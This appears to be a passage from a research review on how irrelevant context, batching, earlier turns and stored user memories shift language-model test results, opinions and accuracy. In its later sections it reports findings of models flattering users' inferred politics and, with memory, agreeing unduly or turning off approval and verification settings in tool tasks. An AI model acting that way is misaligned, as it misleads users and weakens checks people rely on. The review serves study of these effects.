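| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 26.6% |

Accuracy was usually lower for problems later in the prompt, and models did better when the easy problems came first. The earlier problems may not have primed wrong answers to the later ones, since DeepSeek-R1 often skipped questions and some smaller models spent most of their reasoning on the first problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) also found that accuracy fell on later problems, in open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and suggests that earlier reasoning interferes with later reasoning. Replacing the earlier problems with a neutral prime would help to separate interference from the effect of length. Pipal and colleagues used a similar control for labelling tweets. Asking for 25 labels per tweet lowered accuracy, but padding a four-label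 prompt to the same length did not, so the extra tasks caused the drop.

Batching can also improve accuracy. Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, gave OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 up to 15 questions at a time, all from the same dataset. Average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%, while the amount of reasoning per question fell by 76%. On single questions, the models sometimes kept rechecking a correct answer until they ran out of tokens, which counted as an error. In batches, they also applied patterns from earlier questions to later ones. This carry-over was useful, but it would still make a single-question score misleading.

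The average gain doesn't apply equally across datasets, models and studies. Over a third of DeepSeek-R1's improvement came from one dataset of scientific claims, where its accuracy rose from 71% to 97% while o1's rose by one point. The two studies also report opposite results for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy rose from 80% to 91% in Srivastava and colleagues' batches of 15 but fell from 70% to 65% in Pan and colleagues' batches of 2 to 5. The rise was measured on only 100 questions, so part of it could be due to chance.

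### How to keep test items independent

The surest way to keep earlier questions from affecting later answers is to give each item its own context. This doesn't have to cost much more, because many services can process the shared instructions once and reuse the result for every item. Xie and Alanwar recommend separate contexts for ambiguous items, where batching changes the most decisions.

If researchers do use batches, they should randomise the order again for every run. Pipal and colleagues shuffled their tweets once and kept that order throughout, so we can't tell from their results how much any label depended on it. Randomising prevents one order from favouring the same items every time, but it doesn't make the items independent. Randomising left the personality results almost unchanged, because the effect came from having other items in the prompt at all.

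Taking a majority vote over several orders has the same limit. When Xie and Alanwar graded each batch in nine orders and took the majority verdict, 52% to 60% of the changes in verdict between batches remained, partly because reordering a batch doesn't change an item's neighbours. Even a majority vote over fifteen batches with different neighbours disagreed with single-item grading on 8% to 18% of decisions. Researchers who batch items should therefore also grade a sample of them singly, and report both how often the two verdicts agree and how accurate each is.

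Researchers sometimes want to study the shared context itself, for example when they ask whether simulated respondents react to question order as Gallup's respondents did. Separating the questions would remove the effect, so they can instead run every order, report the answers to each question by position, and include answers to each question asked alone as a baseline. They should also swap the answer labels, as Kang did.

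## Do tests on isolated prompts describe a model in ordinary use?

Tests on isolated prompts can misrepresent a model's biases and opinions, because both can change when other text comes first. Giving each test item its own context keeps the items independent, but in ordinary use a model seldom answers a question without other text in its context. When someone asks an assistant for an opinion, the context often already contains earlier messages, documents or notes about the user.

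### Choosing a pronoun

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues added context to a common test of gender bias. The test has 360 sentence templates, each about two people, such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The blank refers to the mechanic, whose gender the sentence doesn't give, and the model has to choose "she" or "he". A model with no bias would choose each half the time.

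The models completed every template in five settings:

- with nothing before it
- after a sentence with a feminine pronoun for the other person
- after the same sentence with a masculine pronoun
- after "The sky is blue"
- after "North is south"

In the mechanic example, the second setting adds a sentence in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her car would be ready in the morning". "Her" refers to the customer, so the sentence gives no information about the mechanic's gender. The third setting changes only that pronoun.

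All five models chose feminine pronouns more often when the other person had a feminine pronoun. When the other person had a masculine pronoun, most models chose feminine pronouns slightly less often, and GPT-OSS chose them much less often. In every model except Llama, the sentences about the other person changed the answers more than the two unrelated sentences did.

| Model | Leaning with no added text | Identified the right person for the blank | Pairs of templates with leftover dependence |
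|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Very little | 62% | 27% |
| Phi-4 14B | Masculine | 74% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Masculine | 74% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Slightly feminine | 58% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Masculine | 45% | 19% |

The researchers also compared the models' answers with people's ratings of how feminine each role seems, using the 279 templates that had ratings. With no added text, the ratings correlated with the answers of every model except Gemma. When a sentence about the other person was added, the correlations weakened and mostly disappeared, and in most models that person's pronoun became the best predictor of the answer. Testing these models only on isolated prompts would therefore overestimate how much they rely on stereotypes in a longer passage.

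Even in the isolated prompts, though, the stereotypes were weak predictors of the answer, generally weaker than the order of the two options. The correlations may also have disappeared partly because the other person's pronoun pushed so many answers the same way that little variation remained for a stereotype to explain.

When Kumar and colleagues asked models which of two people the blank referred to, Qwen did slightly worse than guessing and the best models were wrong a quarter of the time (third column of the table). If a model takes the blank to refer to the customer, repeating "her" is reasonable. Some of the shift may therefore come from misreading the sentence rather than from the influence of a pronoun correctly identified as irrelevant.

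### Does the context only shift an existing bias?

If the other person's pronoun added a fixed amount to a model's existing bias, researchers could measure that amount once and correct for it. To test whether it does, Kumar and colleagues grouped the templates into 180 pairs. In one order, the customer's pronoun comes first and the model chooses the mechanic's. In the other, the mechanic's pronoun comes first and the model chooses the customer's.

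They then applied a test called Contextuality-by-Default, which Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, had used on opinion polls. Imagine that both people's pronouns are settled in advance, and that changing the order flips only as many as it must to produce the observed shift in each one. A flip can turn a matching pair into a mismatched one or the reverse. The share of matching pairs therefore can't change by more than the two shifts added together. Anything beyond that is leftover dependence:

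leftover = |change in matching rate| − |shift in the mechanic's rate| − |shift in the customer's rate|

Suppose a model calls each person "she" half the time in both orders, but gives the two people the same pronoun 90% of the time in one order and 60% in the other. Neither person's rate changes with the order, so the leftover is the full 30-point difference in matching. This leftover was above zero for 19% to 52% of pairs, depending on the model.

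Kumar and colleagues conclude that simple repetition can't explain these cases, but that holds only if a model repeats the earlier pronoun equally often in both sentences. A model with no gender bias could copy the pronoun 80% of the time in one sentence and 20% in the other, and otherwise pick either pronoun equally often. It would then produce the 90% and 60% in the example. The practical conclusion still holds, because a single correction can't remove an effect whose strength varies from sentence to sentence.

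The percentages are less certain. A pair counted if the leftover was above zero with either order of the answer options, so sampling noise could have added some pairs whose true value was zero or slightly below. The percentages also depended heavily on the order of the options. For GPT-OSS, over a quarter of pairs counted when the masculine option came first, but only 3% when the feminine option did.

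People show little sign of such leftover dependence in polls. Dzhafarov and colleagues found values above zero for only six of 73 pairs of poll questions, and all six could be due to chance. The comparison with models is loose, because people answered both questions, but the researchers wrote the first pronoun for the models. *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful* (2017) reports leftover dependence in human choices, so the effect may not be unique to models.

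All five models were open and had fewer than 25 billion parameters. Four ran in a compressed form that stores most weights in about 4 bits each, and the fifth, Gemma, ran uncompressed. Larger models may keep better track of who is who. The study also did not measure how people choose pronouns in the same passages.

### An irrelevant paragraph before a political question

*Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs* (D'Avenia and Basile, 2025) puts encyclopedia paragraphs before the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 statements, such as "All authority should be questioned", and places people on two scales from −10 to 10, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

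The added text was the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article about an everyday object, a kind of music or a US president, with six articles of each type. The models replied in their own words, and another model converted each reply into a level of agreement. Its ratings matched a human reader's on 91% of 200 replies. The researchers combined ten wordings of the request with four instructions that pressed the model to take a side, which gave 40 scores for each paragraph.

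The main results are for a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to refuse less, because the original took no clear position about 35% of the time. The table shows some of the average shifts from the modified model's scores when it was given no paragraph. Positive numbers are shifts to the right or towards authoritarian positions, and an asterisk marks shifts that remained significant after a correction for testing many paragraphs.

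| Paragraph | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Table | +1.19* | +0.33 |
| Sink | +0.68 | +0.97* |
| Classical music | +1.01* | +0.79* |
| Gospel | +0.58 | +1.46* |
| Jazz | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Reggae | −0.16 | −0.24 |
| Donald Trump | +5.25* | +3.01* |
| Barack Obama | −1.58* | −0.57* |

A paragraph about tables moved the model's economic score by over a point, about the distance between the test's placements of Trump and Hillary Clinton on this scale in 2016. An overall statistical test of whether the paragraphs affected the scores gave p-values of around 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This is strong evidence that the effect persists when the request is reworded. But all the scores came from the same 62 statements and one paragraph per subject, so other descriptions of a table might not have the same effect.

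Adding a paragraph about any of the six objects moved this model's economic score to the right, by 0.9 points on average. Much of that shift may come from adding a paragraph on any topic, so the objects can serve as a neutral baseline for the music. Compared with that baseline, classical music had almost no effect on the score, while jazz, hip-hop and reggae moved it about one point to the left.

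This comparison also makes the results more consistent across models. In two versions of Mistral 7B, no object had a significant economic effect, while reggae and hip-hop moved the scores left. In all four models tested, the scores for reggae and hip-hop were 0.8 to 1.3 points further left than the average for the objects. D'Avenia and Basile acknowledge that these genres have political associations, but a user who has been reading about reggae hasn't asked the model for more left-wing answers about economics.

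In some replies, the model seemed to be playing a role. One began "As a sink", and another was written as if by a heavy-metal fan. The instructions to take a side may have encouraged this, and the models were small, so current assistants' answers may not shift by the same amount.

### The default prompt is also a context

Even an isolated prompt can suggest who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave political questionnaires to six large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

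The asker's politics are a cue about the user, so this effect is closer to sycophancy than to priming by unrelated text. But the study also shows why a bare question isn't neutral. When asked to describe the likely asker of a bare question, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. Stating that an academic was auditing the model changed the results by no more than 5 points. The standard test may therefore show how a model answers a presumed researcher, although most users are not researchers.

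### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. A score on school arithmetic problems is good evidence about school arithmetic, but weaker evidence about "reasoning". Likewise, a model's choice of "he" for a mechanic in one isolated sentence is direct evidence about that sentence, but using it as evidence of how the model treats women at work requires a further argument.

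For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review recommends including items that test known sensitivities, such as changes in the prompt. Irrelevant context is another sensitivity that these items should test.

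One way to check an isolated test's validity is to see whether it predicts behaviour in a realistic task. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) did this for gender and occupation by comparing three short tests with three writing tasks: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on all three short tests, but in only two of the nine comparisons on the writing tasks. Picking a model at random would give three out of nine on average.

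Three models are too few to show that the short tests have no value, although four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM gave similar results. The writing tasks also gave conflicting results, so replacing an isolated prompt with one realistic task doesn't solve the problem. A result from writing bedtime stories, for example, may not apply to other tasks.

### Why opinions are more exposed than facts

Researchers can mark a factual answer right or wrong in any context, so an accuracy score keeps a clear meaning, but they have no such standard for opinions. If a model leans politically left after a paragraph on reggae and leans right after one on tables, nothing outside the model can show which answer is its "real" opinion, and it may not have a single opinion.

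*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) roughly compares questions of taste with more factual ones. Five models repeatedly chose between two countries, either with no stated purpose or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, on life expectancy and democracy, had a more factual basis.

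The researchers measured the gap between the average ranks of richer "Global North" countries and poorer "Global South" ones. Between writing tasks, this gap changed by 1.9 places on questions of taste and 0.4 on factual ones. Even on factual questions, 31% of the comparisons between tasks showed a significant difference, against 40% on questions of taste. These shifts aren't all faults, because a writing task can be a fair reason to answer differently. But they show that a score from a bare question may not apply to a Reddit post.

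Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy, as it did with the claims about wind energy, and it shifted some small models' moral judgments.

### The case for an average

A trait can vary with context and still be worth measuring. A city's average temperature is useful even though individual days may differ from it, if people know which months the average covers. On this view, the mistake is to treat a model's result in one context as its typical behavior.

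There is good evidence that some preferences are stable enough for tests on isolated prompts to describe them in ordinary use. Trhlik and colleagues also had the models choose between 50 outcomes, such as saving lives, receiving money or curing a disease. The overall rankings in different writing tasks had an average correlation of 0.96. Trhlik and colleagues report that earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues found preferences that remained stable when unrelated text came before the question.

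More precise claims held less reliably across tasks. About 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. A model's exchange rate between money and a human life typically differed by a factor of 1.9 between the tasks with the highest and lowest rates. A researcher could therefore safely report that a model ranks saving a life above receiving money, but not how much money it treats as equal to a life.

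Repeatable scores are weaker support for this view, because repeating a test in one context can't show how much the result depends on that context. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that models' personality scores hardly varied when it repeated a questionnaire under neutral conditions but shifted when the prompt described different places or life events.

Questionnaires can also miss changes in behaviour. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with an assigned personality described themselves almost identically at the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation. But observers rated the models with strong and moderate personalities as displaying them less strongly at the 18th turn than at the 6th. An average over many contexts would still be misleading if it used only self-descriptions.

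### How to sample contexts

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested the politics of eight open models in 14 languages and concluded that stable estimates require averaging over a broad sample of test conditions. The same approach works for irrelevant context:

1. Define the range of use that the score should describe, such as English conversations with a shopping assistant of up to 20 messages.
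2. Draw contexts at random from that range, and add an empty context for comparison.
3. Put one test item after each context in a fresh conversation.
4. Use the same contexts and items for every model.
5. Report the average, the spread between contexts and the range covered.

The spread has to be separated from random variation in the answers. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, does this by dividing the variation in scores among its sources, such as test items, raters and occasions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to essay marking, and context can be treated as one more source. In the simplest case, with one question and n answers in each context,

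variance between contexts ≈ observed variance of the context averages − p(1 − p) / n

where p is the overall rate. Suppose a model recommends renting over buying in 60% of answers, from 30 contexts with 100 answers each, and the rates in those contexts have a standard deviation of 15 points. Random sampling accounts for about 5 points of standard deviation, which leaves √(15² − 5²), or about 14 points, for the contexts themselves.

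The standard error of the 60% average is 15 / √30, or about 2.7 points. Collecting more answers in the same 30 contexts would hardly reduce it, but using 120 contexts would halve it. Adding contexts would not reduce the 14-point spread, because that is how much the model's behaviour really varies between contexts. Each user has only one conversation, so the spread matters as much as the average.

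Two models with the same average across contexts can also behave very differently. One might recommend renting in 60% of its answers regardless of the preceding text, while the other always recommends it after some documents and never after others. When harmful answers are rare, the average can hide them completely, so researchers should also report the contexts with the worst results.

The first step is the hardest because researchers have little public data on what people's conversations with models contain. For this reason, Lum and colleagues had to write their own prompts for the bedtime stories. Until better data exist, a sample of contexts will partly reflect its designers' guesses about ordinary use. Stating the range of contexts at least lets readers see whether the score covers, for example, a shopping assistant or a school tutor.

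## Do old topics and stored memories affect later answers?

Both can affect later answers, though the evidence is stronger for stored memories. After a change of subject, the earlier conversation often makes a model somewhat less accurate, though it occasionally helps. Notes that an assistant keeps about a user cause more visible problems, because many models include them in answers where they don't belong.

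### Changing the subject

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, gave models six rounds of one task and then a question from another. They used five datasets: news articles to summarise, algebra questions, questions about tweets, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and questions about ageing. This produced 15 different switches between tasks. The earlier rounds contained correct answers instead of the model's own, so its mistakes could not carry over. The table shows how accuracy on the algebra questions changed, as a percentage of the accuracy with no earlier rounds.

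| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (no switch) | +16.2% | +0.3% | −1.4% | +32.9% |
| News summaries | −10.4% | −7.6% | −19.3% | −22.6% |
| Film reviews | +1.8% | −9.2% | −13.1% | +12.2% |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1% | −7.6% | −12.3% | −8.5% |

News summaries lowered the accuracy of all four models, although GPT-3.5's results varied so much that its drop may be due to chance. Film reviews raised Mistral's accuracy and lowered that of Llama and GPT-4. When the final question was about a film review, switching topics changed accuracy by less than 3%, except for a 5% drop for Llama after algebra.

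The baseline had no earlier rounds, so some of these drops could come from adding text of any kind. But Mistral did better after film reviews and much worse after news summaries, which suggests that the kind of task matters too. Gupta and colleagues found that the length of the earlier answers did not predict which task switches would do harm, and that rankings of how different two tasks are predicted this only weakly.

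They also proposed a measure of sensitivity that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. It takes the answer r* that the model gives to question u on its own, and compares its probability with and without the earlier rounds h:

τ = average of [ln P(r* | u) − ln P(r* | h, u)]

A positive τ means the earlier rounds made the model less confident in its original answer, and a negative τ means they made it more confident. When news summaries came before algebra, Llama's τ was 5.2, so its original answer typically became about 190 times less probable. When the earlier rounds were also algebra, τ was much higher, at 31.5, yet Llama's accuracy hardly changed. This is probably because r* is the whole reply, so a model that picks up a new style of answering can get a high τ while still choosing the same option. τ can therefore detect an effect of earlier rounds, but it is a poor guide to whether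 they do harm.

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 198 graduate-level science questions, placing real chats between people and other models before the questions. With about 32,000 to 64,000 tokens of chat, accuracy was 3.5% to 13% lower than with none. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52.4% with no chat to 45.3% with 4,000 tokens, and was about the same with 64,000 (45.8%). Larger models were no more resistant to the effect than smaller ones from the same company.

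Because the chats added length, other people's requests and another model's replies all at once, comparing them with no chat can't show which of these matters.

The study's headline 73% drop in accuracy, however, happened mainly because models stopped following the required answer format, so the scoring program couldn't read their answers. The test put a long series of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and history before the final question, and gave the instructions for answering only at the very beginning. Gemini Flash's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 12.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers repeated the instructions just before the final question, Gemini Flash scored 43.8%.

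### One task spread over many messages

Other research looks at conversations that stay on one task. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues tested models on tasks that a user reveals piece by piece, as the charger shopper might by mentioning the wattage in the first message, the plug in the third and the price limit in the fifth.

When a shopper gives requirements over several messages, a model can answer before it has them all or lose track of an early one. These are serious faults, but they are not evidence of priming by unrelated material, because every earlier message is relevant to the request. A test of priming would put the shopper's complete request in the last message and vary only the unrelated conversation before it.

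### Long reading and debate

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether reading a lot of text changes a model's opinions. They asked six models 51 political questions, on topics such as gun control and abortion, and then asked them again after up to 80,000 words of political writing. Half of the material was conservative and half progressive. The researchers put the texts in the models' context and did not train the models on them, so the changes came from the context.

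The researchers measured stated opinions by asking the model to support or oppose a position. They also gave it tasks that required it to choose an action, and another model judged which position that choice reflected. In a separate experiment, pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns. The table shows the percentage of positions that changed.

| Model | Reading, stated | Reading, actions | Debate, stated | Debate, actions |
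|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 17.8% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 25.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.7% | 15.6% | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 9.1% | 44.4% | 23.9% |

Debate changed models' stated positions more than reading did, but its purpose was to change the other model's mind about the question itself. The reading was also related to the questions, since a conservative book contains arguments for conservative policies, and a reader might have good reason to find some of them convincing. These results therefore show that a model's opinions can change during a long session, but not that irrelevant text changes them.

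The results for actions are also less certain than those for stated opinions. In another condition, the models researched a political subject online and kept their notes in the context. GPT-5 then changed 1.7% of its stated opinions, compared with 13.5% after reading, but it changed nearly the same share of its actions (9.9%, compared with 10.1%). The other models' actions also changed at fairly similar rates in both conditions. One explanation is that many of the actions would have changed whenever the task was repeated. Repeating it with no reading in between would show how many.

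Geng and colleagues tested whether the relevant passages were responsible for the changes in answers. They used software to find the sentences closest in meaning to each question and replaced up to 200 of them with a marker. This did not consistently reduce the changes. With 200 sentences hidden, Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases after reading conservative books. The researchers conclude that the broader framing matters more than specific information. But a text of 80,000 words has roughly 4,000 sentences, so hiding 200 leaves its politics obvious and probably leaves many of its arguments. Long texts on gardening or bridge-building would better test whether models' political opinions shift after reading material unrelated to politics.

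### How stored memories enter the context

A stored memory is usually a short note in plain language, such as "User is vegetarian". Some assistants write these notes during a conversation, and others write them when it ends (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, *PersistBench*, 2026). In the simplest design, the software adds every note to the system prompt of each new conversation, so the model reads them before the user's first question, whatever that question is about.

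Other systems select notes for each question. They represent the question and every note as vectors, and score each note by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the question's:

similarity = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

Here q is the vector for the question and m is the vector for a note. The software then adds the notes with the highest scores, for example the top five. Unless the system also sets a minimum score, it will add notes even when none is relevant. A note can also score high because its subject is similar to the question's, even if it should not affect the answer.

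*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second weakness. A user tells an assistant that they like music with a strong rhythm, and later asks for audio to help them sleep. The software retrieves the note about their taste because both texts are about things to listen to, although the note, while true, has no bearing on what would help them fall asleep. The model may then recommend fast, rhythmic tracks, which defeats the purpose of the request.

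### How often do irrelevant notes leak into answers?

PersistBench tests this with 200 questions, each paired with a set of notes about the user. Across the whole benchmark, sets have 4 to 16 notes, with an average of ten. Some of the notes come from a different area of the user's life than the question, such as romantic relationships when the question is about work, and aren't needed to answer it. Another model scores each answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence, and a score of 3 or more counts as a leak.

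Each of the 18 models answered every question three times. The median leak rate was 53%, counting a question as leaked if any of its three answers leaked. The median rate for a single answer was 28%. The table shows both rates for eight of the models. The last column covers a separate set of 100 questions that a model should use its notes to answer.

| Model | Leaked, single answer | Leaked, any of three | Failed to make full use of helpful notes |
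|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4.0% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18.0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 13.0% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5% | 17.5% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.0% | 40.0% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 55.0% | 86.0% | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 76.0% | 91.0% | 12% |

GPT-4o and Llama included few irrelevant notes in their answers, but they also failed to make full use of helpful notes more than half the time, so they may use notes less in general. Claude Opus 4.5 shows that a model can use helpful notes and still leave out most irrelevant ones.

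These rates are for difficult cases, not ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model generate variations of notes and questions, and used a search program that favoured the combinations causing the most leaks in three test models. They then used three other models to filter the 875 candidates down to 251, and people removed the unnatural ones.

A control experiment better shows what happens with notes not chosen to cause trouble. For 50 of the questions, the researchers replaced the original notes with notes from other items chosen at random. Leak rates fell from 4–59.5% to 2–20%. Even these rates may be slightly too high, because the scoring model is stricter than people. In a check of 52 answers, a human annotator flagged 20 as leaks, while the model's accuracy figures imply that it flagged 25.

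One common error was to apply the user's traits to someone else in the question. The koala prompts showed the same error on a small scale, when what Henry liked affected answers about Michael's favourite food.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested whether old topics make leaks more likely. They put unrelated turns before 50 of the leakage questions, so that each conversation changed subject abruptly at the end. The leak rate on the final question stayed close to the rate without the earlier turns, so in this test the old topics added little to the effect of the stored memories.

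### Memory systems that select their notes

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests complete memory systems, which choose notes from a long history of conversations. It has 1,700 questions about 20 users. In 318 of the questions, the subject is entirely outside the user's recorded interests, so any personal reference in the answer is unwarranted. The answers receive a score from 0 to 100 for avoiding such references.

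| Memory system | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Plain similarity search | 77.6 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 25.7 | 27.3 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 30.5 | 25.0 |

Near-perfect scores are expected without memory, since a model that knows nothing about the user has nothing personal to mention. The comparison between memory systems is more informative. Plain similarity search did the least harm, while more elaborate systems, some of which build a profile of the user's personality, led to more unwarranted references.

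Memory systems that let more irrelevant facts into answers don't always recall useful facts better. On a separate test of recall with GPT-4o-mini, MEMOS scored 78, plain search 49, and Mem0 only 6. Mem0 did worse than plain search both at recalling useful facts and at keeping irrelevant ones out of answers.

Hu and colleagues found that the systems retrieved many notes even for unrelated questions, and that most of these notes had low similarity scores. They also found that models gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. The models' scores dropped when the researchers added memory, which is better evidence than the attention weights that the notes caused the faults.

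### Can models tell which notes to ignore?

A model might mention an irrelevant note even when it can recognise that the note doesn't apply. Feng and colleagues tested recognition separately with a benchmark, RPEval. The model is given a question and one stored preference, and is explicitly told to judge whether the preference applies. It has to decide whether to ignore the preference, use it as support or let it determine the answer.

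When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing at random among the three options would give 33%, so three of the four models did worse than chance. But when the preference should have determined the answer, GPT-4.1 was right 96% of the time. The models seem to have treated a preference as relevant because it was in the prompt.

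That is a poor assumption for stored notes, because software adds them to the prompt without the user's involvement. When given three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people dismissed all of them 75% of the time, while the models did so between 0% and 12% of the time.

Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. The figures only partly support this, since the smallest and weakest model had the lowest score. The models also had to classify preferences rather than answer the user. A model that wrongly labels a preference as useful might still write a good answer, so 12% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 gives suitable advice.

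### Agreement and actions

Stored memories can also make a model agree with the user when it should not. This is closer to sycophancy than to priming, because the memory usually contains the user's opinion on the subject of the question. It still matters here because the user may have expressed that opinion long ago and may not expect it to influence the answer to a neutral question.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, gave the PersistBench questions on this problem to six models, first without memory and then with four memory systems. The average rate of undue agreement was 19.3% without memory. They report that it rose to between 37.5% and 44.9% with memory, while the figures in their own table average 39.8% to 45.1%. The averages hide large differences:

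| Model | No memory | With memory, across four systems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 30.5% | 76.5% to 90.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 47.5% to 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.5% | 37.0% to 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.0% | 35.5% to 43.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 32.5% to 34.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.5% | 7.5% to 8.5% |

The increase is more reliable than the rates. Pulipaka and colleagues recorded undue agreement in 95.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's single answers to the same set of questions, more than twice the rate that Zhang and colleagues found. The two teams used different scoring models, and Pulipaka and colleagues gave Gemini all the notes instead of a selection. The two teams' leakage rates for Gemini 3 Pro were close (33.5% against 29.5% to 38%), so the scoring models may differ mainly in what they count as undue agreement.

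Zhang and colleagues also tested whether personal notes change how an assistant uses software tools. A note might describe the user as impatient in everyday life, while the task is a professional one in which the model has to set options such as logging, approval steps and whether to check the result. An impatient person may want quick answers, but that doesn't justify turning off checks on their work. Across the six models, their figures average to a 39% rate of unsafe settings without memory and between 61% and 76% with it. The paper's introduction gives a baseline of only 5.1%, which doesn't match the table, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the rate rose for every model and every memory system.

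### Sorting notes by subject

Most assistants that add every note to the context add them as a single unsorted list. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested whether headings would help. They had a model sort each user's notes into eleven categories, such as health, employment and finance, and put them in the context under those headings. They kept every note and didn't change the wording. In a second version, the sorting model could add up to two categories, such as "family". A third version divided each category into subcategories.

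They tested all three on PersistBench with seven models. The table shows the average failure rates for these and for a similarity search that added only notes scoring above 0.5.

| How the notes enter the context | Leaked | Failed to make full use of helpful notes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Fixed categories | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Fixed categories plus new ones | 47.4% | 20.7% |
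| Similarity search | 24.4% | 71.3% |

The best version cut leakage by 8.8 percentage points on average, or about a sixth of the original rate. Leakage fell for every model, by amounts ranging from 2 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 14 for DeepSeek V3.2. The subcategories reduced it less, by 4.2 points on average. The 8.8-point figure may be slightly optimistic because it comes from the best of three versions tested on the same questions. The method takes little computation, since the software sorts the existing notes once and then files only new ones.

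Similarity search removed far more of the leaks by leaving out notes, but these included most of the notes the model needed. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off with MemGate, a small neural network placed between the search and the model. For each question, it reduces the parts of a note's vector that make the note look relevant when it isn't, then ranks the notes again. With GPT-4o-mini in one personal assistant, leakage fell from 27% to 3.5%, while the score on a general memory test rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. Both results suggest that careful selection of notes can help more than changing how they are arranged.

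With sorting, nearly half of the PersistBench questions still produced a leak. Sorting also reduced undue agreement only slightly, from 96.5% to about 95%. That is unsurprising, because a note with the user's opinion on a subject goes under the same heading as a question about that subject. Sorting works best when each note clearly belongs to one area of life. A note about an illness that has affected someone's career could go under health or employment, and under either heading it may lead the model to make the wrong connection. The tests used at most 16 notes per user, while a real assistant could accumulate hundreds.

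## Can instructions or longer reasoning cancel the effect?

Neither instructions nor longer reasoning reliably cancels the effect. Reminding a model to be critical or objective leaves most of the shift in place, and telling it to ignore a number can fail completely. Longer reasoning helps most when the model can work out the answer from facts in the question. On choices with no single right answer, it has made one model more responsive to irrelevant text it had read.

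### Reminders to be critical or objective

Zheng and colleagues tested two one-sentence reminders on their five open-weight models. For the 24 workplace choices, such as the greeting-card task, the reminder was "When using external information, evaluate it critically." They tested it in the system prompt and at the start of the message with the task. Averaged over the two positions, the shift after accounts of failure fell from 14.1 to 8.9 percentage points, but this reduction was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.067). The shift after accounts of success grew slightly, from 21.5 to 22.9 points.

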